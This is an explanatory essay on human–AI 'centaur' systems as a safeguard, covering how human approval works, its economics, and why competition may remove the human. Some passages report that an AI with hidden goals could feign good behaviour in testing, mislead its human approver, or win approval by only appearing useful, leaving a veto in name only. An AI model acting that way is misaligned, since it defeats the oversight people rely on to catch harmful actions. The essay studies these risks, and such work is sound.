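# Human–AI "centaur" systems as a safeguard, and the competitive pressure to remove the human

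## Centaur systems and the proposal to use them as a safeguard

In a centaur system, a human and an AI work as one decision-maker, and the human's judgment is required. The name comes from the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth and became familiar through chess, where a person and a computer together could once beat either alone. Some technologists and AI safety researchers see these systems as a way to keep powerful AI benevolent. They reason that an AI that needs a person's agreement to act won't do anything that person finds unacceptable. The arrangement may not last, however, because firms and armies often gain by removing the person.

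Suppose a trucking company uses an AI to bid on freight and requires a dispatcher to approve every bid. The AI finds a load that pays well and proposes a price. The dispatcher reviews the bid for two minutes and notices that the delivery time would keep a tired driver on the road all night. By then, a competitor whose AI bids without human approval has won the load. The dispatcher did the job properly, but the load still travels overnight with a tired driver from the other company.

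### In, on and out of the loop

A centaur system needs a human *in the loop*, which means the system cannot act until the human approves each action. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the human watches and can intervene. A human who neither approves actions nor watches them is *out of the loop*. The easiest way to tell the first two arrangements apart is to ask what happens when the human does nothing. If the dispatcher steps away and the bids stop, the dispatcher is in the loop. If the bids keep going out unless someone cancels them, the dispatcher is on the loop.

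The phrase "human in the loop" is less precise than these definitions suggest. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace the image to early work on remotely operated machines, in which sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back to the motors, and a human operator could join that circuit. They argue that software that recommends a decision has no such circuit, and that "in the loop" also has an everyday meaning of being kept informed without having to act. A vendor can therefore claim to have a human in the loop without saying whether that person decides anything. The EU's data protection regulation also gives firms a motive to involve a person somewhere in the process. It reserves some rights for people subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a firm that does this may escape the corresponding duties.

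Even a person with real authority to override an AI may not use it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), the consultant Mark Neely describes a trial in which 48 physicians did not reliably override a diagnostic AI even after its reliability had dropped to zero.

### The proposal

The case for the safeguard starts from how hard it is to write down human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed ideas for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of fields. They report that moral philosophers have found no satisfactory formal statement of human values, and that every moral theory so far would have undesirable results if a superintelligent machine carried it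 out. A machine told to maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences might alter their brains so that they wanted whatever was easiest to supply. Asking people to list everything they value would not solve this, because people are often unaware of their own values.

But a person can object without having the list. Almost anyone would refuse a plan to rewire everyone's desires, even if they could not name the principle at stake. The safeguard relies on that ability. If the AI cannot act alone, and a person with ordinary human values must approve its proposals before they are carried out, then its conduct stays within what that person will accept, and nobody has to know how to build those values into the AI.

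Versions of the proposal vary in how closely they join person and machine. The loosest gives a person an approval button, and the closest would merge the two. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, defended merging on the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2024. He reasons that AI is improving much faster than people are, and that even if it neither kills everyone nor props up a totalitarian government, people could end up as something like pets, with no say over the future. If superintelligence is going to run the world, he would rather it were human superintelligence, and he sees brain–computer interfaces as one possible way to get there. He conceded that this might be entirely the wrong approach and suggested exploring ten at once. Such an interface, he said, would shorten the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, which would remove some of the dispatcher's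 handicap. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* reports a more modest remark from 2025, that adding more ways for people to give input is "better for safety". Sotala and Yampolskiy listed merging with machines among the more promising proposals for the medium term.

The main alternative to a centaur system is to give the AI good goals of its own. Designers would then have to specify those goals and check that the AI had adopted them, two difficult jobs that they avoid by requiring human approval. The checking may well be harder, since, as Sotala and Yampolskiy point out, an AGI with the wrong goals could pretend to behave correctly during testing. In a centaur system, an AI with hidden bad goals would still need a person to approve each action, though this helps much less if the AI is good at misleading that person. A person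 may also cope better with cases that no designer foresaw. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list this among the usual hopes for human oversight, along with the hope that people are better than machines at taking ethics and social norms into account.

The main drawbacks of requiring a human are slower decisions and added labour. Good goals built into an AI would operate at machine speed in every copy, without a human present. A firm that requires a human has to hire one, and can drop the requirement without changing the AI. Built-in goals are also vulnerable to competition. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that if many AGIs compete, those least burdened by respect for human values may prevail.

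### What the safeguard assumes

Centaur systems can work as a safeguard only if the person who approves the AI's proposals means well, pays attention, understands the proposals, and remains in that role.

Sterz and colleagues asked when oversight reduces risk and arrived at a similar list. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They add that the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

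*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference. Overseers lack it if their stop button does not work, or if everyone in the office ignores their objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". A true centaur system gives the person causal power by design, because nothing happens without their agreement. Taking that power away seems to do further damage. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, and felt that they knew less about the situation. These are self-reports, so they do not establish that the participants actually knew less.

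*Fitting intentions* means wanting to avert the harm. The safeguard ties an AI to the values of one particular human, not to "human values" in general, and that person may be greedy, frightened or cruel, or may simply earn a bonus on every load. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that AGI could give overwhelming military, economic or political power to whichever group controls it. Requiring a human does not protect against that if the human belongs to the group.

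*Self-control*, in this scheme, covers the ability to choose an action, carry it through and stay focused on the job. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a task so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. This kind of oversight becomes more boring as the AI improves.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it. This knowledge can be imperfect, but it has to keep up with the machine, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Passi (2026) argues that the present design of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) hinders oversight, and that long use of AI erodes the mental skills that oversight needs. If so, using a centaur system gradually weakens the human skills it depends on. As remedies, Passi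 proposes interfaces that support critical judgment and workplace routines that keep skills in practice.

The four conditions describe an overseer who is already in the post, and don't cover whether the employer will keep paying for one. In the merged version, the person might remain physically present but no longer matter to how the system thinks. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's view that a computer could so far surpass a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant, leaving a mind hardly different from a pure AGI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who favours connecting brains to computers, thought that doing so would keep people level with AGI for only a couple of extra decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the outcome depends on the engineering. An extension built on the brain's own architecture might leave a person's values intact, while a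 link to very different programs could change how the brain works and produce what they call "cyborg values".

### Three stages, field by field

The disadvantage of requiring a human depends on how good the AI already is. Some writers on AI strategy divide the history of any field into three stages. In the *human period*, people clearly outperform AI, which helps them a little at most. In the *cyborg period*, people and AI have different strengths, and teams of both outperform either alone. In the *AI period*, AI outperforms people, and adding a person makes no difference or worsens the results.

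The periods can be defined more precisely by how best to divide a project's budget, say $1,000, between human labour and AI. In the cyborg period the best split includes some of each. In the AI period the whole sum should go to AI, and moving even one dollar to a human would lower the quality of the result. This can happen even though a person could always accept whatever the AI suggests, because the person has to know when to do so. Someone whose advice is worse than the AI's 99.9% of the time, and who cannot pick out the remaining 0.1%, will make the result worse by contributing.

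Fields reach these stages at different times. Chess has been through all of them. Some fields may never enter the AI period, and others may pass through the cyborg period very quickly or skip it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that software engineering was in its "centaur phase" and that the phase might be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*.

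During a cyborg period, firms keep the human because the human helps them win, so the safeguard comes at no extra cost. In an AI period, somebody has to pay for it. However, the stages are defined by performance at the task, and a person who is useless at the task can still be the one who knows what people want from it. Even the scheme's proponents are unsure where to place a field in which AI does all the work and humans only supply the preferences.

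### Presence, influence and benefit

When people argue about humans in the loop, they often conflate three separate questions: whether the human is still there, whether the human still matters, and whether the human's presence improves outcomes.

The easiest question to settle is whether the system still includes a human, because rules, job descriptions and system designs usually show whether a person must approve an action, may interrupt it, or has no part in it.

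It is harder to tell whether the human still matters, because a person can keep the post but lose influence over decisions. *Centaur or reverse centaur (Asterisk)* (Neely, 2026) describes one way this happens, using a distinction from the novelist Cory Doctorow. In a centaur, the person is in charge and the machine extends what they can do; in a *reverse centaur*, the person serves the machine, checking its output and correcting its errors. Both have a human in the loop. Wilson and colleagues propose asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. Where there is no evident effect, they suspect "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. How often people overrule the machine is a poor measure by itself, since a low count could mean an excellent machine or an inattentive person. A better measure is how often people decide correctly when the machine is wrong.

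In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 questions from safety-related tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans, to AI models and to panels of three online raters. Working alone, the panels were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet, one of the models, was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who picked the correct answer whenever either of them gave it would have scored 78.0%.

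Then the researchers let AI help the raters. In one method, a Gemini model split each question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The panels' overall accuracy rose somewhat, to 64.5%. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, and a safeguard depends on people catching those mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish cause, and the raters were recruited from an online platform, so trained specialists might do better.

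The general evidence on whether including a human improves outcomes is discouraging. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combinations did better than the human alone when the human was the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

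These studies measure correct answers, and they show that adding a person often makes a system worse at its task. The safeguard is meant to do something narrower, which is to let a person stop the system from doing something that people would regret. The studies don't measure how often a person would do that. A dispatcher who agrees with the software 999 times and then keeps one exhausted driver off the road barely changes an accuracy score.

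## Two things the human can contribute: competence and a veto

The dispatcher in the trucking example does two jobs. On most days the dispatcher catches bad bids, such as a price that won't cover the fuel. This is a *competence contribution*, the amount by which a human makes the system better at its task, and a firm will pay for it. On rare occasions the dispatcher refuses a bid that would make money but put an exhausted driver on the road. This is a *value veto*, the power to refuse an action that serves the task but is wrong by human values, and the firm may gain nothing from it.

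### Competence

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and gets each one right with probability *a*. A reviewer checks every answer, corrects a wrong one with probability *d*, and spoils a right one with probability *f*. The hybrid is then right with probability

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

which adds the right answers that survive the review to the wrong answers that the reviewer fixes. The human helps only while the fixes outnumber the spoiled answers, and that means while *a* is below *d*/(*d* + *f*).

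Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's mistakes (*d* = 0.5) but makes one right answer in twenty wrong (*f* = 0.05). If the AI is right 80% of the time, 200 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. The reviewer fixes 100 of those but spoils 40 of the 800 right ones, so the hybrid scores 86%. If the AI improves to 98% and the reviewer stays the same, only 20 answers are wrong. The reviewer fixes 10 of those but spoils 49 of the 980 right ones, so the hybrid scores 94.1%, worse than the AI alone. This reviewer improves the results only when the AI's accuracy is below about 91%.

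The reviewer in this example is no worse than before, but the AI now makes so few mistakes that most overrides change right answers. When the AI is 98% accurate, a reviewer who still catches half its mistakes is worth having only if they spoil no more than about one right answer in a hundred.

In practice *d* and *f* won't stay fixed. A better AI's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, which lowers *d*, and people who have learned to trust the AI override it less, which lowers both. Researchers can measure the two rates separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice, records "corrective override" when a participant overrules a wrong AI and "detrimental override" when a participant overrules a right one. The total number of overrides is much less informative. In a worked case from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations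 in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, but the team's accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they overrule.

Human review helps most when the machine performs badly. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used software to detect fraud, accuse people of it, and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. When a human reviewed the accusations, 44% were wrong, which is still very high, and the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways.

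### Can the human always defer?

One objection is that a hybrid can't be worse than its own AI, because the human can always accept the AI's answer. A correspondence chess player with a good engine, for example, can play the engine's moves.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a perfectly rational person who chooses case by case between a human recommendation and an AI's. Because this person knows how the two recommendations relate to the truth, their choices are at least as good as the better of the two alone. Real people can do worse, and the paper separates two reasons. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, while *discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Someone could accept the right share of the AI's answers and still do badly by overruling good ones and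 accepting bad ones.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study how well agents' predictions can be combined without knowing when each agent tends to be right. They assume that each agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which an agent gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out positive. A fixed rule then turns the agents' probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them or following the more confident agent. They prove that any such rule guaranteed to do no worse than the *least* accurate agent must, in effect, always follow the same agent.

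Twenty loads of freight are enough to see the problem. The AI and the dispatcher each estimate the chance that a load will arrive late:

| Loads | AI's estimate | Dispatcher's estimate | Actually late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 9 | 40% | 40% | 4 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, and each alone would be right on 15 loads. A manager who follows whichever is more confident is right on only 14, because the more confident one is wrong on both loads where they disagree. Averaging their estimates also gives 14.

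Data on how the human and the AI have performed on the same cases can avoid this problem by showing when to trust each of them. The theorem also has an exception. It is always safe to defer to a calibrated agent who is completely certain, because such an agent is never wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious errors. That would suit a safeguard quite well, with the AI running the freight business and the dispatcher stepping in only for outrageous bids. But real dispatchers are sometimes certain and wrong, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

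So a hybrid need not be worse than its AI. But if the person lacks good evidence about when to overrule the AI, they can only be sure of not lowering the score by always deferring, which provides no protection.

### The veto

The value of a veto depends on how much harm it prevents and who would have borne that harm. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is unacceptable by human values, *v* the chance that the human catches it, *H* the harm if it goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the review, including any delay. On average a review prevents *pvH* of harm, so society gains if *pvH* exceeds *c*. The firm or army that runs the system bears only a share *s* of the harm, perhaps through fines or lost customers. If it ignores the rest, it keeps the human only if *spvH* exceeds *c*.

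Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is unacceptable and would do $1 million of harm, that the human catches half of these, and that each review costs $5. The average review then prevents $50 of harm, for a net gain to society of $45. An operator that bears 5% of the harm saves only $2.50 per review, so it drops the human, while one that bears 20% saves $10 and keeps the human. The operator breaks even at 10%. A liability law that raised the operator's share could therefore keep a human in place even if neither the human nor the AI got better at the job. This calculation leaves out pressure from competitors.

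The numbers are invented, and *p* and *H* would be very hard to estimate for a real system. Averages can also mislead. According to the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, human oversight becomes less effective in a crisis, when people have to decide quickly on incomplete information. If so, *v* is lowest where *H* is highest. Suppose that half of the unacceptable proposals would do $1.9 million of harm and the human catches 10% of those, while the other half would do $100,000 of harm and the human catches 90%. The average harm and catch rate are still $1 million and one-half, but the review now prevents only $14 of harm per decision. It would save the operator that bears 20% of the harm only $2.80 per decision, so that operator would drop the human.

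Human review becomes a worse deal for the operator when the reviewer loses competence. The reviewer who lowered a 98% AI to 94.1% adds 39 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. If each mistake costs the firm $200, that adds $7.80 per decision to the $5 review, and even the operator that bears 20% of the harm would rather have no reviewer. It could avoid the extra $7.80 by having the reviewer leave ordinary answers alone and refuse only proposals that are plainly unacceptable.

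### Why the veto depends on competence

In principle, then, a firm could drop the human's corrections and keep the veto, but a person who can't follow a proposal can't judge it. A dispatcher reviewing a single bid can notice that the driver is tired. If the AI instead proposes next month's schedule for 4,000 trucks, the dispatcher will probably sign it without noticing the tired driver. This is a *nominal veto*, one that exists formally but that the human lacks the time, information or attention to use.

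As AI improves, its proposals are likely to become longer and harder to follow, which can lower *v*. In the example above, if *v* drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the operator that bears 20% of the harm would spend $5 on review to save $4, so it drops the human, although society would still gain $15 per decision from the review. If *v* falls below 0.05, the review isn't worth its cost to anybody.

Long use of AI may also erode people's oversight skills, as Passi worries. This is a newer form of a problem that safety researchers call the "ironies of automation". *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, explains that organisations tend to automate the basic analysis and leave the hardest cases to people, expecting them to do better without the drudgery, even though people learn to handle hard cases by practising on easy ones.

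One reply is that human preferences still matter after humans have no competence left to contribute. Scharre (2016) gives a medical example in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security. Machines keep a patient on life support alive, and humans decide whether to continue. The family should not lose its say because a ventilator can do something they can't.

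This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that a human must approve each action. People can state their preferences in advance, as they do in a living will, and then be absent when the decision is made. They can't foresee everything, which is why we want a person present. But the family at the bedside relies on somebody to explain the prognosis, and if an AI writes the explanation, their veto is only as reliable as what it tells them.

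### What others say the human is for

Scharre writes mainly about weapons and distinguishes three roles for the human. The human is an *essential operator* if the weapon can't work accurately and effectively without one. The human acts as a *moral agent* when judging whether the use of force is appropriate, and as a *fail-safe* when able to step in if the weapon fails or circumstances change.

All three roles appear in a story he retells from the air campaign over Kosovo in 1999. Two American F-15E jets went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia with a bomb that an officer in one of the jets steered remotely, using a heat-sensing camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The tape later showed an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar. A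 satellite-guided bomb would not have needed steering, so the officer would not have been an essential operator, but the crew could still have been moral agents and fail-safes if they had a view of the target and a way to abort.

The essential operator supplies competence and the moral agent supplies the veto. The fail-safe supplies some of both. It also exposes a weakness in the first formula, which counts every mistake equally. A weapon that misidentifies one aircraft may go on to misidentify the next ten. A human who approves each shot interrupts that sequence, which limits the damage even if the human is no better than the machine at identifying aircraft. Scharre's model is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The machine tracks and aims, and a person confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the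 way.

Scharre expected automation to take over the essential operator's work in many settings, but thought the roles of moral agent and fail-safe far harder to automate. He conceded that the pressures that drive a military to automate the operator's work, above all the need for speed, could also interfere with those two roles. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023) questions the centaur model itself, predicting that AI will direct teams of humans in key kinds of warfare. A soldier in such a team could still refuse an order, but might know very little about the plan behind it.

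Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who write on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, also name three roles for the human, none of which is competence at the task. They want a human to act as a fail-safe, to be accountable so that a court can hold someone responsible for a war crime, and to exercise moral agency so that a machine never decides who dies. They would keep the human even if machines made fewer mistakes overall, because machines make different ones. Image-recognition software, for example, has mistaken school buses for ostriches. By default, they would have a person choose the targets, and they would allow looser control only where states have agreed on an exception.

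It is unclear whether a person who watches a machine kill is still a moral agent. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, argues on theoretical grounds that operators may come to feel morally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does under their authority, much as commanders do for their troops. The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* offers some evidence against this, since people without a real choice felt less connected to the crash.

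Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons lawmakers want a human involved, and few of them fit under competence or a veto.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Competence or veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | Mostly competence, sometimes a veto |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Both |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Neither |
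| Dignitary | Spare people from judgment by a machine alone | Neither |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Neither, but it affects who bears the harm |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Neither, unless the person really checks |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Neither, though it can buy time for a veto |
| Warm body | Keep a job | Neither |
| Interface | Connect the system to its users | Neither |

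In a friction role, the delay that the veto formula counts as a drawback is the purpose. Accountability should strengthen the veto by raising *s*, but it can weaken it if the blame falls on an employee. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes responsibility without having had the power to change the outcome. They describe how the US Navy charged the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with homicide after a collision in which confusing touchscreen controls had played a part. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. An operator might pay for a liability sponge even if *v* were zero. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns of "scapegoating", and notes that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control.

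Crootof and colleagues also describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they see a weakness in an algorithm and add a human to cover it, assuming that the two sets of strengths will add up. But a combined system has its own problems, such as handovers and wandering attention.

### Whether human judgment deserves the trust

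A veto is only as good as the judgment behind it, and the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller thinks people overrate that judgment, at least in war. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Decades of psychological research show how badly bias, emotion and exhaustion distort decisions, especially in danger. Soldiers do feel compassion, but Heller thinks stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good. He also argues that a human, not the weapon, makes the decision to kill, because the weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it in advance.

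Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that he treats soldiers as irredeemably flawed while judging machines by what they might become. Real systems learn from limited or unsuitable data and have no conception of the value of a life. Marta Bo, in a separate reply, doubts the claims that machines are more accurate. She also says that whether machines are better than humans is the wrong question, because many states are choosing to team the two. She asks instead how a team works and whether the AI ends up shaping the human's choices.

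In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller concedes that some decisions need human judgment, such as recognising that two boys are holding toy guns, and that machines may never match soldiers in close fighting in a crowded city. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where it obeys the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, and the state that wants to use it would have to prove that it does. He also grants that automation bias is a serious danger in human–AI teams when the AI is wrong. When the AI is right, the danger is "undertrust", where people overrule good advice for no good reason. His worry corresponds to *f* in the first formula.

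His test measures compliance with the law, but a value veto is also supposed to cover lawful actions. The two sides disagree about more than evidence. Schwarz and Renic care about a soldier's capacity to choose not to kill, while Heller thinks that sparing people whom a soldier may lawfully kill is more likely to make war crueller in the end.

Heller's evidence counts against the veto, because a tired or biased person will miss things, but it counts more heavily against soldiers who choose their own targets. An enraged soldier with a rifle can start a massacre, while an equally enraged officer who can only approve or refuse a machine's proposals can't add targets. The worst that officer can do by approving is allow what the machine would have done alone. Refusing can also kill people, because a rocket will land on the base if a C-RAM operator hesitates for too long.

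## The argument that competition removes the human

Even a freight company that bears enough of the harm from its bids to make a dispatcher worth paying for may go out of business if its rivals bid without one. *Removal pressure* is the gain a competitor gets by dropping the human or cutting the human's role. The argument that this pressure eventually removes the human has five premises:

1. Requiring a human costs time or money.
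2. Rivals can drop the human and still have a system that works.
3. The gain from doing so is large enough to decide who wins.
4. The harm that the human would have prevented falls mostly on others.
5. Nothing binds all the rivals at once, such as a law or a treaty.

If all five premises hold, operators that require a human either drop the requirement or lose ground to competitors that already have. This can happen even if nobody wants it, since a chief executive who values the dispatcher's judgment is under the same pressure as one who doesn't. But the premises can hold in one field and fail in another. During a cyborg period, for example, the third premise usually fails because a firm that drops the human gets worse results.

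### How the argument developed

Sotala and Yampolskiy made much of the economic argument in 2015. They observe that a machine may be cheaper than a salaried person once it does the job *almost* as well, so a human can become uneconomic before the machine is better. They also explain why the last piece of human work is so tempting to cut. Halving the human's part of a job can at most double its speed, but cutting that part from half the job to a hundredth could make the job 50 times faster. They give 99 times, but 50 is the most their own halving rule allows. They were discussing how quickly people and AIs might develop AGI, but a dispatcher is the same kind of bottleneck. If the AI finds a load in one second and the dispatcher takes two minutes to approve it, a faster AI barely helps, while removing the dispatcher makes each bid 121 times faster.

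Sotala (2018), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, warned of a "race to the bottom of human control", comparing it to governments undercutting each other's taxes to attract business. Following the philosopher Robert Sparrow, Sotala lists military disadvantages of keeping a human in control, beyond the operator's salary. A remotely piloted aircraft needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and a submarine that has to stay silent can't use one at all. Sotala also argues that startups are likely to adopt autonomous AI first, because they have much less to lose than established companies if it malfunctions. If the startups succeed, established companies have to follow, so their caution doesn't protect the rest of the industry for long.

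*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) treats the process as evolution. In a scenario it calls speculative, people check an AI's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction they remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency". Companies and countries that resist the trend lose to those that don't. Hendrycks also answers the hope that AIs will keep humans around because varied groups make better decisions. A jury may be more accurate than a single expert, but Hendrycks argues that this doesn't hold for a jury of adults and toddlers, with humans in the toddlers' position relative to AIs.

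Selection also acts on the AIs. Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by being useful to its owner or by merely appearing useful. In a hybrid, an AI that is good at winning approval will seem more convenient than one whose proposals invite questions. The human could then stay in the loop with a veto that exists in name only. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws on the same argument and gives the related example of AIs helping people build more intelligent successors that are harder for humans to interpret.

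In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They expect companies with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and they give two reasons why it may grow. Employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards and minimum wages for human workers, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. Firms also stop training people for work they expect to automate, so fewer people are worth employing.

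Kulveit and colleagues' main addition concerns the fifth premise. Voters might ask the state to protect human roles, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on changing policy and public opinion. A state that depends on taxes from AI profits also has less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer needs. Laws requiring human roles would therefore come under the same pressure as the roles themselves. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

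*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that progress in AI continues without interruption. This objection applies mainly to predictions about society as a whole. In a field where AI already does better without a human, the pressure to remove the human would remain even if progress stopped.

### How fast selection works

Hendrycks borrows three conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. All three can hold for a rule that a human must approve every action. Firms differ in whether they have the rule, they mostly keep the same policy over time, and those without the rule may grow faster.

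Suppose hybrids hold 90% of a market, and in each period their business grows by a factor 2% smaller than that of rivals without humans. Hybrids start with nine times as much business, so after *t* periods the ratio of hybrid business to human-free business is

9 × 0.98<sup>*t*</sup>

The two are equal when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 9 / −ln 0.98, or about 109 periods. If the hybrids' growth factor is 20% smaller, 0.8 replaces 0.98 and they fall to half the market after about 10 periods.

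The small disadvantage would be hard to notice at first. With the 2% gap, hybrids lose less than 0.2 percentage points of market share in the first period and still hold 88% of the market after ten. Legislators have a century to respond before the hybrids lose their majority if a period is a year, but about two years if it is a week.

The example assumes that the gap stays constant, though it would probably widen as the AI improved. It also assumes that no firm changes its policy, but in practice firms copy successful rivals, which would speed up the decline. The example may also overstate the decline, because it assumes that customers won't pay extra for human review and that firms without humans never suffer for their mistakes.

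Changing that last assumption can reverse the result. Suppose accidents, lawsuits and regulators destroy 3% of the human-free business in each period. Its growth factor drops to 97% of what it was, below the hybrids' 98%, and the hybrids gain ground. With the 20% gap, the losses would have to exceed 20% per period for the hybrids to gain ground. The larger the gain from removing the human, the larger the losses from mistakes must be to protect the human's role.

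### Two games

Rivals might avoid this by agreeing to keep their humans. Whether they can depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement. The table shows one rival's payoffs in two games in which two rivals each choose to keep or drop a human. The other rival faces the same payoffs.

| Game | Own choice | If the rival keeps its human | If the rival drops its human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping always pays | Keep | 3 | 0 |
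| | Drop | 4 | 1 |
| Dropping pays only if the rival drops | Keep | 3 | 0 |
| | Drop | 2 | 1 |

When each side gains 1 by dropping its human, whatever the other does, both drop their humans and end up with 1 instead of the 3 they would have had by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep the humans won't hold by itself, because each side does better by breaking it. A penalty larger than 1 would solve the problem if somebody could detect the breach and collect the penalty. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time may also keep their humans for fear of retaliation.

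When dropping the human benefits a side only if its rival does the same, the game is a stag hunt. A side that drops first gets 2 instead of 3, perhaps because an unsupervised system endangers its owner. Each side wants to keep its human as long as the other does, so an agreement can hold without a penalty if each side is confident that the other will comply. With these numbers, keeping the human is the better choice only if the rival is more than 50% likely to do so too. That confidence may be hard to achieve when a rival can drop its human by changing a software setting that outsiders can't see.

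Keeping the human is harder still when a firm has more rivals. Suppose a firm has 99 rivals, each with an independent 99% chance of keeping its human, and that the firm would benefit from dropping its own human if even one rival did so. The chance that all 99 rivals keep theirs is only about 37%.

Freight bidding resembles the prisoner's dilemma, because a company without a dispatcher takes loads from companies that have one. Competition over some military systems is closer to the stag hunt. An accidental war would hurt both sides, so arms agreements have a chance of working. The argument that competition removes the human usually assumes the prisoner's dilemma, though Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop selection.

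In both games, the rivals are worse off if everyone drops the human. But if the harm falls entirely on others, the rivals may be happy with that outcome. If two freight companies both dismiss their dispatchers, each saves a salary, while the tired drivers and other people on the road bear the risk. The companies have no reason to seek an agreement to keep them, so someone else would have to impose one.

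### Why control might be good business

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think market forces will mostly favour human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factories had to reorganise around it.

They accept the removal argument for a human who must approve every action. They write that in most settings, such a person becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses to "a less safe solution". But they consider this an extreme form of oversight and expect people to keep control in cheaper ways. Auditors can test a system before release, and monitoring software can alert a person when something looks wrong. Engineers can limit the AI's permissions, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it at preset limits.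 A freight company might review only bids that would keep a driver on the road past midnight, at a small fraction of the cost of reviewing them all.

This is a serious answer to the first premise, but someone has to decide in advance which bids need review, so the centaur offers less protection against cases nobody foresaw.

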